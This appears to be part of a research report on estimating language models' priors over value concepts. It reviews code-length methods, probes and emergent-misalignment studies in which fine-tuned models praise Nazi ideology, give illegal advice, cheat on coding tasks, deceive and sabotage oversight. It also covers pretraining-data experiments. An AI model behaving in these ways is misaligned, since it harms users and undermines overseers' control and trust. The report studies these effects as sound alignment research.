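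Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was 0.92. Results were similarly strong for 99 networks on the harder CIFAR-100, apart from three with negative regret. Those three classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly, so the theorem didn't apply. They also derive a guarantee on test error from the regret, but at 95% confidence it multiplies the average regret by 40.

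The theorem measures a network's description length relative to the networks that the same procedure would produce if the inputs stayed fixed and the labels varied, so it does not give the prior mass of a concept. If the target determines every label, the labels can't vary, and a procedure with no randomness always produces the same network. That network takes zero bits to describe, however improbable the target was at the start.

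Regret also includes memorised label errors. If a fifth of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the errors contain about 720 bits of unpredictable information. A network that memorises them has zero loss on the training labels at the end, so all 720 bits count as regret and would hide a prior disadvantage of 10 bits. EDL removes most of this noise because test labels with the same error rate are just as unpredictable.

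### The shortest program that adapts a model

Sequential coding measures the information in one training run. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the *complexity* of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to a given model's weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly selects a style of response. The paper's version is that pretraining makes short programs sufficient for many complex tasks.

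No general method can find the shortest program, so the search for short ones used several methods. The program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples on which it fine-tunes the model, or the weights of an adapter. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Ordinary Python libraries did not count towards the length.

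They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. For translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

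The pretrained models needed far longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following (roughly 0.6 and 3 megabytes). SmolLM3 kept improving at mathematics until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either model. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as less than a kilobyte, though 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.) Part of this drop in program length may come from post-training on data for these tasks, since both models had already seen the training examples for mathematics and instruction following.

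These results also show why the size of a weight change is a poor measure of information. The largest dataset in the study takes about 30 million bits, while SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters. Storing even one bit per parameter would take about 100 times as much space as the examples that produced the change.

By the rule for code lengths, a program of 4,358 bits corresponds to a prior mass of at least 2^-4358. With that prior mass, the Occam bound guarantees an error below 1% with 95% confidence after about 302,000 random examples. This estimate seems far too high, partly because each code length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program.

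Upper limits are especially unhelpful for comparing concepts. Suppose a search finds a program of 4,000 bits for the target and one of 4,010 bits for a competitor. The shortest programs might be 3,500 and 2,500 bits long, which would reverse the order and make the gap a hundred times larger. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test value concepts, but a trainer who used their method to compare two value concepts would have this problem.

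### The volume of weight space

Prior mass also has a geometric meaning. The probability that a network with randomly drawn weights shows a behaviour is the share of weight space that produces it. Scherlis and Belrose estimated this share for small trained networks and got about 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M.

They start from the trained weights, choose a random direction and move along it until the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by a set amount (0.01 nats of KL divergence for Pythia). The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. In n dimensions, the volume of the region inside this boundary is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions.

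The power n makes this average hard to estimate. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the radius is 1 in almost every direction but 1.1 in one direction out of a million. Since 1.1^1000 is about 10^41, those rare directions account for almost all of the volume. A researcher who tries 1,000 random directions will probably miss them and get an answer about 35 orders of magnitude too small. Real networks have millions of parameters or more. Scherlis and Belrose found that this simple method, although correct on average, nearly always gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small.

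Sampling more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly reduced the error. The optimiser's records from training help identify these directions. Large overestimates are unlikely, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger volume estimate is probably closer to the truth. The method still covers only weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without a large change in behaviour, so it leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere.

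For fine-tuning, the random weights would have to be centred on the pretrained model instead of a fresh network, and the researcher would have to choose how widely to spread them. For a uniform distribution, doubling the width in every direction adds one bit per parameter to the description length of any region inside it, or about 31 million bits for a network the size of Pythia 31M. This addition cancels when two concepts are compared, but errors in estimating their description lengths do not. A prior advantage of 1,000 to 1 is far smaller than the errors Scherlis and Belrose had to correct.

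EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, later tried to use volume to recognise models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, with mediocre results. Adding random noise to a model's internal activity separated the aligned and misaligned models much better than adding it to the weights. Volume also worked poorly for detecting unusual inputs. The group said it had no current plans to continue this research.

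### What a value probe finds

A *probe* is a simple formula, fitted to a network's internal activity, that detects whether a text involves some concept. Probes can show that a model represents a value, but this is not necessarily evidence that the value has a high prior.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, built probes for ten values, including integrity, equality, curiosity and courage, in six open assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 720 short texts in which GPT-4o had scored every word for relevance. Although the training texts discussed the values only in general terms, each probe also responded most strongly to its own value in stories about particular events and in reasoning about decisions.

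They then steered the models along the directions the probes had found. This changed which of two actions a model chose and whether it judged that an event involved the value. It had no significant effect on judgements about general statements, perhaps because the models were already almost certain of those.

The study gives good evidence that these models represent the ten values and can use them in decisions. But probes worked for all ten values in every model, so their success can't show which value a model would follow when two conflict. A probe for "what the user would like to hear" would presumably work too. The researchers also did much of the selecting, since the relevance scores defined what each probe was trained to detect.

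Reading a value from a model can take very little information. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) compared pairs of everyday situations, such as a toothbrush that feels soft and one that hurts the gums. They used the direction along which an OpenAI text model's representations of the pairs varied most. They needed labels only to choose which end meant "more pleasant", which takes one bit of information. With this direction, they identified the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time, close to the 74.6% achieved by an older model fine-tuned on the whole training set.

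This supports Wentworth's hope for a simple embedding, at least for pleasantness. It doesn't show how easily training would make a model act on that direction, because the text model produces representations and doesn't choose actions. Steering comes closer to measuring a prior if the researcher works out how many bits of evidence a given steering strength is equivalent to, as Bigelow and colleagues did with examples in prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, and they tested models only after fine-tuning.

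### Coding the same cases under two sets of labels

Sequential coding could compare the target with a close competitor directly. The researcher collects separating cases and labels them all twice, once as the target requires and once as the competitor does. Two copies of the same base model then train on the two sets of labels, with the cases in the same order and all settings equal. For an ideal learner that ends up certain of the matching concept each time,

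EDL under the target's labels − EDL under the competitor's labels = log2(competitor's prior mass / target's prior mass)

In the worked case, encoding the ten labels takes 13.2 bits when they favour accurate replies. It takes only 3.2 bits when they favour welcome replies, because the learner assigned those labels a high probability from the start. Both runs end with the same test loss, so their EDLs differ by 10 bits, which makes the competing concept, welcome replies, about 1,000 times more probable under the prior.

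The comparison removes several errors that affect a single measurement. Both sets of labels use the same answer format, so the bits needed to learn it should largely cancel. The researcher could reduce any remaining difference by first training the model on cases where the two concepts agree. For an ideal learner, those cases don't change the odds between the concepts, though they might strengthen a real network's existing bias toward one of them. Each set should also contain equal numbers of yes and no answers, because otherwise one copy could save bits by learning which answer is more common.

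A third concept could still distort the estimate. If the separating cases are all about novels, "be blunt about fiction" fits the target's labels as well as "be accurate" does, and the EDL reflects the combined prior mass of both. Using separating cases from many subjects would reduce this problem, and testing each trained copy on new subjects would show whether any of it remains.

The labels should also reflect the model's own behavior. A model that learns to mark the accurate reply as better might only have learned to predict a judge. Encoding a complete reply would test the model's own behavior, but most of the bits would encode the reply's wording. A compromise is to take two fixed replies, calculate the probability that the model would write each one as the Assistant, and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The label's code length is then the number of bits needed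 to encode the choice between the two replies.

A researcher could first try the method on small networks pretrained on artificial documents, where one concept underlies 1,000 times as many documents as another. If gradient descent treats frequency as an ideal learner would, the measured difference between the two concepts should be close to 10 bits. For a large model, a better check is to use the measured difference to predict how many mixed examples the model needs before it switches concepts.

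No published study appears to have made this comparison for value concepts. The closest, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), compares competing features in images. Networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. They could use the digit's shape, a colour that often went with the right answer, or a small watermark that was highly informative but came from a large set of patterns.

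Marty and colleagues assume that a network uses whichever feature gives the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the cost of the labels under that rule. They estimate the length of each rule by sequential coding. With N examples, a more complex rule wins once

N > (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for even odds, with a prior disadvantage divided by the average evidence per example.

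Suppose, with invented figures, that the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per label, the shape rule takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 extra per label, and the watermark rule takes 5,100 bits and none extra. The colour rule has the shortest total code up to 2,500 examples, the shape rule between 2,500 and 40,000, and the watermark rule above 40,000. The middle range resembles the range in which goodness has a shorter total code than both a crude rule and the annotators' approval. In the experiments, the features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts.

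The result supports using code lengths to predict which of several concepts a network will select. But these code lengths reflect how easily a network learns colours, shapes and watermarks, whereas a pretrained language model's prior over value concepts comes from text.

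## What fine-tuning and changes to pretraining data reveal about the prior

Several groups have compared value concepts more roughly by fine-tuning models on examples that fit both a narrow concept and a broad one. Such examples can't change the odds between the two, so the model's behaviour on other cases shows which one the prior favoured. In the best-known experiments, models trained only to write insecure code also began to praise Nazi ideology and give illegal advice. A general concept of bad behaviour may therefore be easier to select than a rule about code, and perhaps the same is true of good behaviour.

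### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. They then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. They call this effect *emergent misalignment*. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models.

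Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, as the persona account predicts. A third control model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned.

These results reveal the prior only if the competing concepts fit the training examples equally well, and an ordinary malicious character fits them less well than the narrow concept "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before". Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the malicious character adds a flaw to 50% of programs, while a model following the narrow concept adds one to 95%. Each flawed program then favours the narrow concept by 0.93 bits, and 6,000 of them favour it by more than 5,500 bits. The competing concept must therefore be something like "always write insecure code, and be malicious elsewhere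 too", which fits the code as well as the narrow concept does.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, so a rate of 20% does not necessarily mean that those odds are 1 to 4. When Betley and colleagues required answers in the form of Python code, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no effect before. They found the same pattern after training GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers like 666 and 911. The effect was strongest when the test questions resembled the training data in format. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that using a different judge or threshold to score identical answers can also shift the measured rate substantially.

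Pretraining seems able to make the broad concept probable without any training as an assistant. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It then answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the code of a web application. In this setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. The comparison is imprecise because some outputs, such as a script that opens a window saying "join my cult", count as both insecure code and misalignment.

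In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In this report's terms, it has a short description given what the model already contains.

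Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and found a feature that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment.

Reinforcement learning made models without safety training much more misaligned than safety-trained ones, but the two kinds differed little after ordinary fine-tuning on written answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because that method trains a model on its own outputs. If so, the prior depends on the training method in this case.

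### The narrow solution

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines this narrow solution. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026), the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, is much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

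An efficient solution can have a high prior in the PAC-Bayes sense. Suppose the prior is a bell curve of width σ in every direction, centred on the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning moves the centre by a distance d without changing the width. The KL divergence is then

d² / (2σ²) nats

If the broad solution requires a move of 10σ and the narrow one a move of 12σ (invented figures), the prior penalizes them by 50 and 72 nats. The difference of 22 nats, or about 32 bits, makes the narrow solution more than three billion times less probable, although its weights move only 20% further. Doubling σ while keeping the distances fixed reduces the difference to about 8 bits. Stability could also affect a solution's probability, because a solution that still works after small changes to its weights occupies a larger region of weight space.

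Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed as they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no good example, because the apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became.

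In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on chemistry answers that people had written for an online forum. One dataset contained the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other contained the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. This complicates the idea that fine-tuning data acts as evidence about a character, because it is hard to see how good chemistry answers could be evidence for a malicious one.

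Forgetting is a simpler explanation, though it can't fully explain the results. Training on any unfamiliar data would partly overwrite what a model learned in safety training, and the model would fall back on its pretrained behaviour without selecting a new concept. But when Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question, the scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3. Forgetting also doesn't explain why training on secure code leaves a model aligned when training on insecure code does not.

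### Which questions the effect reaches

Emergent misalignment appears more on some questions than others, and the model's state before fine-tuning partly predicts which. Zhang and colleagues measured the original model's internal activity on each test question along 150 random directions, then used these measurements to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores, whether the measurements came from the pretrained model or the assistant. Different training datasets still produced different patterns of misalignment, so the prior alone does not determine where it appears.

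Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler measure. They took 822 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

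The figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported it for the layer of each network where it was strongest. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. But open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

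They also found evidence against the idea that all this training selects the same concept. Rewriting the training data in another format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the direction that separated misaligned from aligned activity after training on medical advice was similar to the one after training on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but almost unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). In a misaligned model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

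Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not come from the model adopting a general evil persona. As further evidence, they instructed the original models to be evil and found no consistent relationship between how harmful an answer was and how far its prompt was from the training data. These results count against a switch of character that affects every answer equally. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters, since a prompt close to the training data could make the bad characters more probable.

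The results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) show that "narrow" and "broad" are only two points on a scale. The researchers trained models to misbehave in one of twelve settings, each combining one of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to tutor badly in finance as well, but its summaries would suffer less. Such a model seems to select something like "mislead people when teaching them", a concept that extends beyond medicine but doesn't cover all harmful behaviour.

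### Reversing the effect with good examples

If the prior strongly favoured good behaviour, a few good examples might restore it. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 insecure programs, then trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though they give the total as 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of its answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

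The quick recovery may mainly show that gradient descent gives recent examples extra weight, rather than that the prior is good. An ideal learner would not recover so quickly, because it ignores the order of independent examples. If good and bad examples carry equal evidence, 140 good ones cancel only 140 of the 6,000 bad ones, and the malicious concept remains much more probable.

Mixing the good and bad examples avoids the problem of order. With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the programs were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The feature for morally questionable characters became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, well below the share at which the answers changed. This pattern is compatible with log odds that move steadily, as are the abrupt shifts in Arora and colleagues' small networks.

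Some quick recoveries in other experiments have a more mundane cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

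Every safe answer was long and every risky one short, so the data could not separate "be careful with people's money" from "write at length". The finding doesn't directly overturn Wang and colleagues' result, because Rao and colleagues tested a different model and relied mainly on one dataset. But researchers should check for differences like this one in length before treating the number of examples in such a recovery as a measure of prior odds.

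Realignment seems dependable with more data. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on 4,100 good examples from a single setting, and misalignment fell almost to zero in most cases. The choice of setting made little difference, although it had mattered a great deal for misalignment. A likely reason is that the models had already had extensive safety training, which would favour good behaviour. Because that advantage comes from training the assistant, the result is weak evidence about the base model.

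Askin and colleagues also show that people can't always tell from reading an example which concept it favours. They had misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer mathematics problems, then fine-tuned the original model on those answers. Its rate of misaligned responses rose from 6.7% to 25.6%, although mathematics problems have little to do with values. A trainer sorting these examples by hand would probably count none of them as separating examples.

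### Good behaviour in general and the exact target

In 2021, before this research, OpenAI's PALMS project fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 examples written to reflect a chosen set of values, and the model's answers moved towards those values. Together with the realignment experiments, this makes it plausible that a small number of examples can select a general direction from bad to good.

The intended value concept is only one of many concepts in the good direction. An honest assistant would write secure code, but so would one that wants approval or one that simply follows instructions. Suppose a misaligned model gives malice 99.8% of the probability, approval 0.15% and the intended concept 0.05%, and that each good example provides two bits of evidence against malice. After ten examples, malice has fallen to about 0.05%, while approval has risen to 75% and the intended concept to 25%. Asking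 the model what it would do as ruler of the world would reveal almost nothing wrong, although approval is still three times as probable as the intended concept, as it was before the examples.

A single score for good and bad would have hidden several differences in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A model they trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. After realignment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* addresses the problem by measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type.

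The general direction is easy to learn, which is still useful to a trainer because early examples could rule out openly malicious concepts. The remaining examples would then have to separate the target from other concepts that also produce good behavior in ordinary conversations, and none of these experiments measured how many examples that takes.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

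A more direct way to study the prior is to change the pretraining data. Askin and colleagues did this with small networks that they pretrained on artificial data. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which they called aligned and misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself. In one task, the network read a sequence of items and could reply with either the last item (aligned) or the first (misaligned).

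Four otherwise identical networks were pretrained on data in which the share of misaligned answers ranged from 32.5% to 100%. All four were then trained to give aligned answers in every setting, and finally to give misaligned answers in a single setting. On the easiest task, the rate of misaligned answers in the other settings stayed between 15% and 18%, regardless of the pretraining share. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% as that share increased.

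This is evidence that pretraining matters, but only for the harder task. Even there, some of the increase may be left over from pretraining, because the measure doesn't subtract the misaligned answers a network already gave before the last stage. The 100% case confirms that a concept's share of the training text is not its prior mass, because a Bayesian learner whose prior matched the shares could never have learned to give aligned answers in that case, but the real network largely did.

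Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the experiment on actual language. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The data for two more models included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, depicting AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios.

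The table gives the share of bad choices, also expressed as log odds. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the first group of scenarios but not the second.

| Text about AI | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Log odds (bits) | Bad choices, other scenarios | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | −0.29 | 40% | −0.58 |
| Mostly removed | 31% | −1.15 | 22% | −1.83 |
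| Bad AIs added | 51% | +0.06 | 40% | −0.58 |
| Good AIs added | 9% | −3.34 | 6% | −3.97 |

Adding text about good AIs moved the odds by about three bits in both groups, while adding text about bad AIs moved them by a third of a bit in one group and not at all in the other. This difference would make sense if ordinary text already contains many bad AIs and few good ones. For example, if 0.9% of the text is about bad AIs and 0.1% is about good ones, adding another 1% about bad AIs roughly doubles their share, a gain of 1.1 bits, while adding 1% about good AIs multiplies theirs by eleven, a gain of 3.5 bits.

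Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model shows when it plays a given character. This is close to the prior that matters for fine-tuning, but it is a distribution over answers, and many concepts can produce the same answer. A rate near 50% on two-option questions may also mean that a small model is partly guessing.

The differences survived post-training with about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about good AIs, a gap of 2.4 bits. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, while the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Probably few of the safety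 examples were separating examples, which would help explain why the gap persisted.

Two other findings fit a simple Bayesian account less well. Before post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs made more bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text, but after post-training it made fewer. The timing of the data also mattered, which it would not for an ideal learner. When text about good AIs appeared only in the final 1% or so of pretraining, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when such text appeared throughout, although the short final stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

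Tice and colleagues also found that training on the added documents about good AIs did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. If the documents' only effect were to raise the prior odds of a good character by three bits, we would expect some protection, though thousands of bad examples could easily overwhelm an advantage that small.

Larger models may respond differently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents to the training of a model similar to o4-mini, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. On the original scenarios, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved worst, though the differences were smaller than before. In realistic conversations, the two scored about the same on five of seven tests, and each did better on one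 of the other two. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

The researchers at OpenAI caution that they used one kind of document, added it late and left out safety training. They also suggest that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more salient, since both sets of documents improved some of the conversation scores. Their model may also have learned a narrower concept than intended. The documents about good AIs fit both "AIs in dilemmas like these choose the good option" and "the Assistant behaves well", but only the second concept affects how a model handles a coding task. The added text would have to show an assistant behaving well in the ordinary work it will later do to separate the two.
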